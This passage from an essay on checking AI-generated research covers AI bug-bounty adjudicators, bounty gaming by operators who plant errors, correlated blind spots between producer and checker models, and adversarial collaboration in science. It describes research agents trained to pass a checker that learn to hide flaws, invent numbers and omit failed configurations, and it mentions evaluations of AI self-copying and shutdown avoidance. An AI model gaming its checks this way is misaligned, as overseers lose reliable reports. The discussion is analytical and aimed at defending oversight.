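The filters would save the adjudicators some time, but most of the reports people read would still be false, and the filters would discard a few reports of real errors before anyone saw them.

Newer models may do considerably better. The test gave GPT-5 only text, so it could not try to reproduce the reported flaws. Many of its mistakes came from reports that depended on screenshots or concerned products outside a programme's scope. Zheng and colleagues found that models spotted invalid reports of one type of flaw more reliably when given a list of common reasons for rejection. An AI adjudicator for research should have the programme's rules, the paper's code and data, and the ability to run the code.

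More recent experience with curl suggests that even strong models have difficulty deciding what counts as a vulnerability. In May 2026 a scan with Anthropic's Mythos listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team spent several hours on them and accepted one, of low severity. Three described behaviour that curl's documentation already mentions, and the other was an ordinary bug. Stenberg finds that AI systems still misjudge which bugs are vulnerabilities and how severe those vulnerabilities are, though he says human bug hunters do too.

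If hunters have access to the same model as an AI adjudicator, they can rewrite a false report until it passes and then file that version. So the adjudicator's acceptance should not be enough to release payment. It could reject reports whose demonstrations fail to run, merge duplicates and sort the rest, while a person confirms each payment. The organiser could have people judge a random sample of the rejected reports to estimate how many real errors the adjudicator wrongly rejects.

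### When one operator makes the errors and collects the reward

All these filters assume that the hunter might be wrong. A hunter who planted the error is certain to be right. If an operator spends $m$ on having an agent write a faulty paper, and then has a second agent report the error, the profit is

$$b-c-m.$$

With a $100 bounty, almost free reports and AutoResearchClaw's $3 to $15 a run, the operator would make at least $85 a paper.

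Deposits do not prevent this, because the programme returns them when it confirms the error. The operator knows the answer from the start and can supply a perfect demonstration and a working repair. Every success also improves the hunter's track record. The share of reports confirmed would rise towards 100%, so the programme might appear to be doing unusually well while paying for errors it had caused.

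ERROR protects itself from planted errors by choosing influential older papers, but that would leave new work by agents unchecked. Choosing papers at random helps if each paper has a small chance of being selected. If a programme opens one paper in 50 to hunters, a planted error earns $2 on average, while the paper containing it costs up to $15 to produce. But an operator who was going to write the papers anyway has no extra cost and could still profit from adding errors to them.

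A better defence is to make the producer's operator post a bond for each paper and lose $B$ if an adjudicator confirms an error. Someone who runs both agents then makes $b-B-c-m$, which is a loss whenever the bond is at least as large as the bounty. This defence doesn't require proof that the two agents have the same operator, which could be very hard to get.

This protection costs honest producers money. If a paper has a 30% chance of containing a serious error and hunters find half of those errors, a $100 bond costs the operator an average of $15 per paper. That is as much as an expensive AutoResearchClaw run, but far less than the thousands of dollars spent on each agent in the case studies. Bonds would also give operators a reason to dispute every report and to hide run logs that might help a hunter. A programme that uses bonds should require the logs in advance and have someone other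 than the operator make the final decision.

The conflict of interest matters even if nobody plants errors deliberately. A company that earns money from both a research agent and an error-hunting agent loses some income from the second whenever it makes the first more careful, so it might put off the improvement. A bond gives the company a reason to improve the research agent sooner, and nobody has to establish whether the errors were intentional.

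## Blind spots shared by producer and checker

A research agent usually checks its paper before submitting it, so any errors left are ones it missed. An error hunter with the same weaknesses may miss most of them too, even if it is good at finding errors that someone else planted.

Two checkers have correlated misses if an error that escapes one of them is more likely than average to escape the other. If the first misses a share $m_1$ of the errors and the second a share $m_2$, the chance that both miss a given error is

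$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1m_2 + r\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between their misses. At $r=0$ they miss errors independently. At $r=1$, which is possible only if their miss rates are equal, they miss exactly the same errors.

Suppose a batch of papers contains 60 errors and two hunters find 30 each. If they worked independently, we would expect both to find the same 15 errors and both to miss another 15. Suppose instead that 20 errors appear on both lists. Each hunter has then found only 10 that the other missed, so together they have found 40 and missed 20, or 1/3 of the total. Setting $1/3 = 1/4 + r/4$, where $r$ is the correlation between their misses, gives $r = 1/3$.

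The second hunter finds half of all the errors but only 10 of the 30 that the first one missed. Whether a second hunter is worth paying for depends on that one-third, which an ordinary recall test doesn't measure.

Misses can be correlated even if the hunters have nothing in common, simply because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose the chance $p$ of missing an error varies evenly from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, and the hunters are otherwise independent. Then $n$ hunters all miss a share

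$$\int_0^1 p^n\,dp = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

of the errors. For two hunters this is one-third, as in the example. Six hunters would miss one-seventh, or about 9 of the 60 errors, whereas six fully independent hunters who each find half would miss about one. For a paper with a 30% chance of containing a serious error, a clean verdict from all six would leave a risk of about 6% instead of 0.7%.

### Estimating how many errors remain

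The total number of errors in real papers is unknown, so it is tempting to estimate it from the overlap between two hunters. Ecologists do this with fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back and fish again. If two-thirds of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about two-thirds of the population. The method is called capture-recapture, and for the two hunters it gives

$$\hat N=\frac{30\times 30}{20}=45.$$

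The two hunters have found 40 errors between them, and an estimated 5 remain, but the real number is 20. The estimate is too low because it assumes that the hunters find errors independently. The errors that one hunter finds are easier than average, so the other hunter's success rate on them overstates its recall across all errors.

Worse, the estimate of remaining errors falls as the hunters become more alike. If both had found the same 30 errors, capture-recapture would give a total of 30 and suggest that none remained, although half of the errors would still be there. To measure $r$, an organiser will usually need papers with planted errors.

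### People share blind spots too

Human reviewers also learn from the same textbooks and follow the same fashions. Wessel was addressing this problem when he estimated a 52% chance that he and a trainee had both made the same copying error.

The classic experiment comes from software, where engineers had proposed having several teams write the same program separately and letting the programs vote on each output. This is very reliable if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested that assumption with 27 students at two universities, who each wrote a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs.

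Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, while independent failures would have produced about 126 such inputs, working back from the test statistic that Knight and Leveson report. Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when the computer rounds its numbers. Using students from two universities did not prevent shared faults, since all the ones the researchers analysed involved programs from both.

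Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents, using the same specification. They tried 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, of which 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

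One of the agents' programs failed on 10,469 inputs, which raises the number of joint failures expected by chance and makes the agents' 3.7-fold excess look misleadingly small next to the students' tenfold excess. The agents' 13 programs in Pascal, the language the students used, had 419 joint failures, where fewer than three would be expected if the programs failed independently.

The number of programs that fail at once is more informative. When the students' programs failed together, an average of three out of 27 failed. The agents' results imply that about 18 of the 48 programs shared one mistake, which made them fail on the same 419 inputs. (If 18 programs share it, then 5,406 of the 17,296 possible groups of three contain at least two of them. Majority votes in groups of three would then fail 131 times on average, which is what Ron and colleagues found.) The programs should have computed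 the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

On this task, the agents' mistakes seem to have been rarer than the students' but more widely shared. Of the agents' 48 programs, 27 never failed, compared with 6 of the students' 27. We can't tell from one small, geometry-heavy program how general this is. In a 2025 study of creative tasks, Wenger and Kenett similarly found that language models' answers resemble one another much more than people's do.

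Both comparisons are about producing work, not checking it. A closer test for research would give pairs of human reviewers and pairs of AI systems the same papers, with the same planted errors, and compare $r$ for the two kinds of pair. The human pairs should include people from different fields, because a red team can recruit such people.

### Models that agree on wrong answers

The largest studies of shared mistakes use multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers two public leaderboards, HELM with 71 models and one run by Hugging Face with 349. When both models in a pair got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On Hugging Face the figures were 42% and 13%.

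These percentages from Kim and colleagues measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, whereas $r$ measures whether they fail on the same question. The percentages matter when a checker solves a problem itself and compares its answer with the producer's. If both are wrong on the same 10% of questions and agree on 60% of those, 6% of all answers are wrong but pass the check. On the other 4%, the two disagree, and somebody can investigate. Such a checker also marks down correct answers that it can't find itself, and Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated weaker models and underrated stronger ones.

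(Some of the agreement may be innocent. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will look as if they share a mistake.)

More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models. Its measure takes how often two models agree and removes the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. In a simple version applied to the 60 errors, the two hunters have the same outcome on 40 (both found 20 and both missed 20), compared with 30 expected by chance. The excess is 10 out of a possible 30, again one-third. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is.

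Question difficulty probably explains little of why stronger models make more similar errors. Their errors could be more alike because they miss only hard questions, which have tempting wrong answers, but Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose only slightly with difficulty.

They also had nine models judge written answers from 39 others, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although on the multiple-choice version of the questions the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. An operator who picks the agent whose papers a particular model rates highest may therefore be picking one that shares that model's blind spots.

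It would be wrong to conclude that better models make worse pairs of checkers. They share more of their mistakes, but they also make fewer. Two hunters who each miss half the errors with $r=1/3$ both miss 33%. Two who each miss 30% with $r=0.6$ both miss

$$0.3^2+0.6\times0.3\times0.7\approx 22\%.$$

The stronger pair leaves fewer errors, though a larger proportion of what either one misses will escape the other as well.

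None of this evidence comes from tests on research papers. Apart from the judging test and some ratings of job applicants' CVs, it comes from multiple-choice questions. A checker has to notice an error without a list of answers to choose from, and models that share misconceptions about school and university subjects won't necessarily overlook the same flaw in an experiment.

### What gets past the checker

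Correlated misses do the most damage when the checker decides which papers survive. Suppose half of an agent's drafts contain a serious flaw, the hunter catches 60% of the flawed drafts and never rejects a sound one, and the agent replaces each rejected draft until one passes. Out of every 100 drafts, 50 sound ones and 20 flawed ones pass, so the share of accepted papers with a flaw is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.4}{0.5\times0.4+0.5}\approx 29\%.$$

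This is better than 50%, but the hunter has already missed every flaw that remains. An independent hunter with the same recall would reduce the share to 14%. Running the same hunter again helps only if it missed some flaws by chance. GPT-5, for example, found 31% of the errors in FLAWS that it had missed the first time. But repeating the check won't catch a flaw that the hunter can't recognise.

About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found in their programs involved two or more programs. They suggest one possible reason, which is that compilers and tests had already removed most of the individual mistakes and left the ones that many people make.

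Training can make this much worse. Suppose 50% of an agent's drafts are sound, 30% have a flaw the hunter always catches and 20% have a flaw it never catches. The operator trains the agent to get papers past the hunter, so each kind of draft becomes more common in proportion to how often it passes. If every sound draft passes, training removes the visible flaws and leaves 29% of drafts with a hidden one, the same share as simply replacing the rejected drafts would leave.

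But real hunters raise false alarms, and honest results often have loose ends that attract them. Suppose the hunter rejects 10% of the sound drafts and none of those with a hidden flaw. Each round of training then multiplies the ratio of hidden flaws to sound drafts by $1/0.9$. After 20 rounds the ratio has risen from 0.4 to

$$\frac{0.4}{0.9^{20}}\approx 3.3,$$

so 77% of the drafts are flawed, compared with 50% before training. Meanwhile the share of drafts that pass has gone up from 65% to 98%, and to the operator the agent appears to have improved enormously.

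Any consistent advantage for flawed drafts, even one smaller than 10%, grows with further training. AutoResearchClaw's test results suggest that such an advantage might come from invented numbers, since more of its papers reached the acceptance mark when nothing stopped it from inventing them. Training can also teach an agent to hide flaws that would otherwise be visible, for instance by leaving 19 failed configurations out of the paper.

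An operator can retrain the hunter on the flaws it has been missing, but somebody else has to find them first. It also helps to keep at least one hunter out of the agent's training and use it only to measure the result. If its verdicts and those of the training hunter diverge during training, the agent is probably learning to pass the training hunter's checks instead of writing better papers.

### Starting with a fresh context

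The easiest remedy is to have the same model check the paper in a new session, without the conversation in which it wrote the paper. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) took arithmetic and mathematics problems and put the same wrong step either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. On average, 14 open models were 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the mistake appeared to be their own.

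The models were able to correct these mistakes. Tsui attributes their failure to do so to their training data, in which people and models seldom correct themselves partway through an answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89% of the gap. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, had little or no gap to begin with.

That 64.5% was for planted errors, so it may overstate what a fresh context can do. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected in their answers. When he showed these to the models as somebody else's work, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8%. The models might have caught some of the rest with a better prompt, but for many of them the model probably didn't know the right answer in any context.

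*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found just as little benefit from a fresh session in longer documents. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean and planted five errors in each. When it reviewed them in a fresh session, it scored an F1 of 28.6%, against 27.1% in the session where it had written them, a difference that could easily be chance. A second review in the original session reduced the score to 21.7%. The fresh session also found mostly the same errors as the original one.

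Starting the checker in a fresh context takes almost no effort, and there is no good reason to skip it. But the checker will still have any blind spots that come from training, because a fresh context removes only those that come from the conversation.

### Using another developer's model

Song also gave the documents to GPT-5.4, from a different developer, with the same instructions as the fresh Claude session. In the first run of each, the results came out remarkably like the example of the 60 errors:

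| | Example | Song's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Errors present | 60 | 150 |
| Both hunters found | 20 | 35 |
| Only the first found | 10 | 21 |
| Only the second found | 10 | 29 |
| Neither found | 20 | 65 |
| Correlation between misses, $r$ | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Errors remaining, by capture-recapture | 5 | 17 |

An organiser who relied on capture-recapture would have expected 17 more errors when there were 65 more. GPT-5.4 found 43% of all the errors but only 31% of those Claude had missed.

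The mixed pair still found more errors than two fresh Claude sessions, 85 compared with 64. Much of this benefit may come from adding a better model rather than one from a different developer, because GPT-5.4 was better than Claude at finding errors. On the 29 documents where the comparison was possible, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 sessions found 76, a difference small enough to be chance. A third model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found only two additional errors.

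Song also measured how much two sessions' lists of errors overlapped, as a share of all the errors that either session found. The overlap was 52.2% between two Claude sessions, 46.1% between Claude and GPT-5.4, and 36.5% between Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last figure is low partly because Gemini 2.5 Flash found fewer errors, and a short list can't overlap much with a longer one.

The experiment has other weaknesses. A program decided which findings matched a planted error, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. The Claude session in the table was the best of three, which found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Which model does better may also depend on the material, since Claude did slightly better than GPT-5.4 on programs and much worse on tutorials. Programs and tutorials are closer to research than multiple-choice questions are, but they are not research papers.

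The larger studies also suggest that using a checker from a different developer helps only a little. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for accuracy and other features. On HELM the difference was 2.2 points, while pairs in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13.5 points more often than pairs of average accuracy.

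Changing tools also did little to prevent shared failures in the missile program. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs written with the same coding tool and 55% of pairs written with different tools, which usually ran different developers' models. Majority votes among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but more than 80% of this improvement came from outvoting the one very bad program. Almost all the remaining failures came from the circle mistake, which voting can't remove when two of the three programs share it.

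For important papers, it is still worth adding a check by a second developer's model if that model is about as good as the first. A much weaker model may be worse than a second run of the strong one, because it misses more errors and would have to miss very different ones to make up for that.

### Running checks instead of reading

Tools like SKEPTHICAL's recalculate totals and download cited papers. They are useful because a program that adds up a column does not depend on how a language model reads the text, so it can catch an error that every available model would miss when reading.

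A model often decides which tests to run on a program. If it wrongly believes that the circle through three points is always the smallest one enclosing them, it will write that belief into both the program and the test. The two will then agree, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

Tests also have to include the cases where the error matters. The circle mistake affected 419 inputs in a million, so a program with it had a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. Catching it 95% of the time would take about 7,000 tests. That many tests are easy to run if somebody knows the right answers. Ron and colleagues had a carefully tested reference program to compare against, but new research rarely has one.

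Knight and Leveson describe proposals to do without a reference by running two separately written programs and treating the output as correct whenever they match. If about 18 of the agents' 48 programs shared the circle mistake, and someone compared one of those 18 with another program picked at random, the second would have a 36% chance of containing the same mistake. If it did, no number of tests comparing the two would reveal the mistake.

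Running a check is most valuable when something other than the models determines the result. For example, rerunning a configuration on fresh data can show that it is useless even if the producer and the error hunter both judged it useful.

### Auditing a random sample by hand

People can also audit a random sample of the papers that passed every automatic check. The papers have to be chosen at random, not because an AI system flagged them, since the audit is meant to find errors that the system doesn't notice.

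Suppose the 60 errors are scattered over 20 papers. After the two hunters have found their 40, experts check five of the papers, chosen at random, and find every remaining error in them. On average they will find 5 of the 20 missed errors, and multiplying by four gives the correct total of 20, whereas capture-recapture suggested 5. A single audit of this size is imprecise, and chance could easily move the estimate to 12 or 28, but even an estimate of 12 would leave an organiser much less complacent than an estimate of 5.

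Experts will not find every error. If they find half of the missed errors, the estimate falls to 10, so it is best read as a minimum. People are also not independent of models that learned from human writing. The students in 1986 had trouble comparing angles when the computer rounded its numbers, and some of the agents had the same trouble 40 years later.

Audits are the most expensive of these remedies, but their cost depends on the sample size, not on how many papers agents produce. Auditing fifty papers estimates the share with undetected flaws about as precisely for a collection of 10,000 papers as for one of 1,000. Unlike the other remedies, audits also supply a set of real errors that the current hunters miss, which an operator can use to retrain a hunter or choose a better second one.

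## Adversarial collaboration between rival researchers

A producer and a checker who believe the same theory can easily overlook the same flaw in a study. Adversarial collaboration brings together researchers who expect different results, so each side has a reason to look for flaws the other would miss.

A red team also looks for flaws, but its members usually have no theory of their own to defend, whereas adversarial collaborators have usually published work that the result could undermine. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes red team members as playing devil's advocate, which a person can do without disbelieving the claim. Adversarial collaboration also differs from debate, where a judge decides which side has the better argument. Rival researchers may argue about the design for months, but they use new data to settle the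 question.

### From goal setting to Kahneman's protocol

Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, who studied motivation at work, had conflicting results on whether it helps to let people take part in setting their goals. Erez found that it did, while Latham found that it made little difference if the goals were equally hard. In 1988 they published experiments they had designed together, with their colleague Edwin Locke as the neutral party. Much of the conflict came from how each laboratory treated people who had no say in their goals. Erez's experimenters told them curtly what to achieve, while Latham's gave them reasons. An error hunter could have checked every number in both sets of papers without discovering this, because the laboratories meant different things by an assigned goal.

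The psychologist Daniel Kahneman developed and named the same idea without having heard of this study. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, he describes his dislike of "angry science", in which critics attack the weakest argument in a caricature of their opponent's view and nobody concedes anything in reply. He had claimed that people regret what they did more than what they failed to do. Two friends, Tom Gilovich and Vicki Medvec, then found that old people spend more time regretting things they had not done. Kahneman answered that such regret is wistful and not very intense. The three ran an experiment together and found that this regret was mostly wistful but could be intense, so nobody had been entirely right.

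His next collaboration, with Ralph Hertwig, was harder. They disagreed about whether the conjunction effect disappears when people think about frequencies instead of probabilities. The conjunction effect is people's tendency to judge a detailed description (a bank teller who is a feminist) as more probable than a broader one that includes it (a bank teller). Both men wanted to win and neither entirely trusted the other, so they chose Barbara Mellers as an arbiter.

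Their 2001 paper included a protocol for others to follow. It requires both sides to accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and lets each side propose another experiment after seeing the results. The arbiter has to keep careful records, because people who dislike a result may dispute what they had predicted.

### The steps

*Bioethics and the value of disagreement* lists four main steps, and researchers who have tried the method recommend adding a neutral party:

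1. The rivals write down exactly where they disagree, in words that both accept.
2. They choose a test for which their theories predict different outcomes. If both theories give a result a 90% chance, seeing that result won't help anyone choose between them.
3. Before they collect any data, they record their predictions, the analysis, and what each possible outcome would mean for each theory.
4. A neutral party settles arguments about the design and, ideally, collects and analyses the data.
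5. They publish the results together, whichever side the results favour.

The second step can be the hardest, because rival theories are not always meant to explain the same thing. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports on a collaboration called INTREPID, explains that a test on which all the theories yield predictions may concern only a side issue for some of them. It adds that those theories' proponents may need extra assumptions to make any prediction at all, and may have little confidence in it.

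### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate Consortium used adversarial collaboration to test two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. Global neuronal workspace theory, developed by Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, holds that people become conscious of something when a network broadcasts information about it across the brain. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is especially important in this network. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory holds that consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself in a particular, unified way. Its proponents expect to find such a network mainly at the back of the brain.

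The results appeared in *Nature*. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, describe how 256 people looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each picture stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and everyone could see it clearly. The consortium recorded brain activity in three ways:

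- Functional MRI, used with 120 people, tracks blood flow. It covers the whole brain but is slow.
- Magnetoencephalography (MEG), used with 102 people, measures the brain's magnetic fields. It is fast but less precise about where a signal comes from.
- Electrodes inside the skulls of 34 epilepsy patients gave fast and precise recordings, but only from the places where surgeons had put them.

The rivals agreed on the predictions, the criteria for passing or failing, and how to interpret each outcome. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023), four months before the consortium announced its results. The consortium tuned its analysis of the MRI and MEG data on a third of the participants and then applied it to the rest.

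Neutral teams did the research, but they were not entirely separate from the theories' proponents. ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, the project's web page about the paper, lists a proponent of integrated information theory among the leaders of the sites that recorded from electrodes, although other people collected and analysed the data there.

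Each theory did well on some predictions and badly on others:

| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the information about what a person sees? | Predicted that the back would hold the most and the front would add nothing. The results agreed. | Predicted that the front would hold it. The front held information about the kind of picture but little or none about which way a face was turned. |
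| What happens while the picture stays on the screen? | Predicted activity at the back for as long as the picture lasted. It passed, although information about orientation faded after half a second. | Predicted a burst at the front when the picture appeared and another when it vanished. Only the first burst occurred. |
| Which areas synchronise? | Predicted lasting synchrony among areas at the back. The synchrony was brief. | Predicted brief synchrony between the front and areas that recognise faces or objects. The planned measure did not show it, but one that the consortium tried later did. |

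The missing second burst was the most serious problem for the workspace theory. Of 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of bursts. The analysis could detect such pairs, since it found them at ten electrodes elsewhere in the brain. A later search with looser criteria found one prefrontal electrode with two bursts, but they came earlier than the theory predicts.

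The main problem for integrated information theory was the lack of lasting synchrony. Even its success with the second prediction depended on just 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back of the brain, the only ones there that stayed active for as long as the picture was shown.

### How each side read the result

The consortium declined to name a winner and gave each side space to respond. Tononi's side considered its first two predictions confirmed and suggested several reasons why the third had failed. Only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered for this prediction, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted. The consortium had also included electrodes that the original plan would have excluded.

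These excuses are of different kinds. Anyone can check the complaint about the electrodes by comparing the analysis with the plan. The shortage of electrodes is a fact that the consortium also mentions. But the suggestion about lower frequencies changes the prediction after the result is known, so it can't count until a new experiment tests it.

The other side's reply, *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'*, emphasises the results that favoured the workspace theory, including the burst of activity when a picture appeared. It also argues that the study could not test the theory's most central predictions, which concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing, because participants could see all the pictures. This is a reasonable point about the theory, but Dehaene could have raised it when he helped to develop the predictions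 and refine the design. Ferrante and colleagues chose clearly visible pictures partly so that nobody could blame a failed prediction on a weak signal.

Outsiders were also divided. Zimmer (2025) reported in *The New York Times* that 124 experts had signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience and criticised the experiment for not testing the theory's fundamental claims. Ferrante and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They tested proposals about where in the brain consciousness arises, which a theorist could give up while keeping the mathematics behind them.

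A separate adversarial collaboration was already studying the two theories in animals when these results appeared. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out experiments on monkeys and mice, in which researchers can place electrodes where they need to in order to test the theories.

### Why the losing side finds an explanation

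Kahneman had seen something similar about 40 years before his lecture, when he and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect. He designed an experiment, and she agreed that the result he expected would contradict her theory. He got that result, but within minutes she found a plausible explanation of why it fitted her view. This happened several times. Then she designed a test of his theory, the result went against him, and he found a way to reconcile it with his view.

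Kahneman called this the "15 IQ point benefit", because people seem to become cleverer as soon as they see a result they don't like. He thought this happens because people reason forwards from their theory before an experiment. To predict the unwelcome result, they would have to add an extra assumption, and it is hard to think of the right one among the many possibilities. Once they know the result, they can work backwards to an assumption that produces it. They sincerely believe that their only mistake was agreeing to the test.

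Daniel Kahneman publicly retracted a chapter of his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* after other researchers discredited many of the studies it described, but he noticed that his own view of how the mind works did not change at all.

Kahneman still thought the method was worth using. Its results are often messy, and he came to see this as a good sign. Researchers tend to choose experiments they expect to support their theories, usually without realising it. A rival pushes for experiments that might contradict those theories, so both sides are more likely to learn where their theories fail. The collaborators also ended up on friendlier terms in every case he was involved in.

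### What the participants think

Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock, psychologists who promote the method, are more hopeful than Kahneman about changing minds. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 people from 18 projects and heard from 29, who had worked on 13 projects. They asked these 29 whether they or their adversaries had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave more complicated answers, for example that the study had shown when each side's intuition holds.

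No respondent said that the results favoured their opponent's view over their own, and five complained that their opponents had not changed their views enough. If any participants clearly lost, they either did not reply or did not think they had lost.

The participants were much more positive about the quality of the research. Most rated it higher than that of their other work, and nobody rated it lower. Conflicts were rare and mostly minor, and 27 of the 29 would do it again, although 9 of them would be choosy about the circumstances. But participants were rating their own papers, and everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project. People whose collaborations had collapsed might have given very different answers.

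The arbiters' testimony is the most persuasive because they had no theory to defend. They could see what each team would have done alone, and thought the teams might well have reached confident, contradictory conclusions. Some participants also became more sceptical of other research in their field, because they had seen how easily a study's design can favour one answer.

The method is slow, however. Zimmer mentions that 42 scientists worked on the Cogitate study over seven years, and a typical collaboration, though far smaller, still takes more effort than an ordinary project. Isch and colleagues therefore recommend it for selected disputes, not for science in general. (Projects that give the rival hypotheses to language models are partly an attempt to make it cheaper.)

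### How severe are the tests?

Clark and three co-authors also argue in *American Scientist* that a rival has a strong motive to insist on a severe test, because the rival wants the hypothesis to fail. They say preregistration and open data make it harder to rescue a favourite hypothesis but do not require anyone on the team to want it to fail.

They take the idea of a severe test from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who agrees with them. Mayo (2024) holds that a result is evidence for a claim only to the extent that the test "would probably have found C flawed, just if it is", where C is the claim. One way to put a number on this is

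$$\text{severity} = 1-P(\text{the claim passes this well}\mid\text{the claim is false}).$$

Mayo (2025), in *Severity and Adversarial Collaborations (i)*, distinguishes between how well data fit a claim and how hard anyone has tried to find the claim's flaws. The agent that reported the best of 20 useless configurations illustrates the difference. If it had named one configuration in advance, a useless one would have shown a gain of at least 1.9 points only about 3% of the time, so the severity would be 97%. But the best of 20 useless configurations shows a gain that large 44% of the time, which reduces the severity to 56% even though the reported gain is the same.

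She bases her support for adversarial collaboration on the rivals' motives, not on particular studies. Cogitate is a good study to examine. In one of its tests, integrated information theory correctly predicted that the back of the brain holds information about what people see. But the visual areas are in the back of the brain, and many other theories predict the same result. The theory could be false and still pass, so the pass is weak evidence for it. The rivals knew this and had agreed in advance not to treat the test as a critical one.

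By contrast, lasting synchrony is a more distinctive prediction of integrated information theory, and a second burst is a more distinctive prediction of the workspace theory, but both predictions failed. The test would probably have detected a second burst if there had been one, since the same analysis found such bursts elsewhere in the brain. It is less clear that the test would have detected synchrony, because there were few suitable electrodes. Some of the synchrony comparisons favoured "no effect" by a factor of only 1.15, where a factor of 1 would mean that the data favoured neither side.

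Having a rival did not make every test severe. Each side wants tests that could count against the other's view, but each can refuse a test that threatens what it cares about most. They may settle on a test that neither side would much mind losing.

### Agreeing in advance how much a result should count

Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston (2023), in *Accelerating Scientific Progress Through Bayesian Adversarial Collaboration*, propose using Bayesian statistics to score rival theories on a common scale of evidence and add up the support for each over time. A study can then be useful without settling the dispute, which is perhaps too much to expect of one study.

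In a simple version, each side states in advance how probable its theory makes each outcome. Those probabilities determine how far a result should shift belief:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{theory A})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{theory B})}.$$

Suppose that theory A predicts a signal in the brain and theory B predicts none. Supporters of A admit beforehand a 20% chance that the electrodes will be in the wrong places. Electrodes in the right places would detect the signal 95% of the time, and electrodes in the wrong places would give a false positive 5% of the time. Theory A therefore gives a positive result a probability of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 77%, and theory B gives it 5%, the false positive rate.

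When the experiment finds nothing, the odds in favour of A should fall to 0.23/0.95, or about a quarter, of what they were. Someone who was 90% sure of A should now be 69% sure, while a critic who gave it 10% should now give it 2.6%. Both have responded correctly to the evidence without changing sides. This is a more charitable explanation of Kahneman's observation, but it does not fit his experiments with Treisman, since they had agreed that each result would contradict the theory.

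The calculation also shows why researchers should estimate the chance of a flaw before the experiment, so that they can't exaggerate it afterwards as an excuse. If theory A is true, there is an 83% chance that the electrodes were in the wrong places, so its supporters have a good reason to blame the electrodes. They still have to lower their confidence in the theory to 69%, because they had put the chance of misplaced electrodes at only 20%. Without that estimate, they could have said afterwards that the electrodes were always likely to miss the signal, and barely lowered their confidence.

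The Forecasting Research Institute tried something similar with a question that no experiment can settle. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably bad) by 2100. The concerned group were experts on the subject, and the sceptics were mostly forecasters with excellent records. According to the institute's 2024 report, neither group moved much towards the other, and the final median forecasts were 20% among the concerned and 0.12% among the sceptics.

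The participants also looked for events that could happen by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best questions they found was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point. The gap may be so hard to close because, under the formula, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely to appear if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not to move from 0.12% to 20%.

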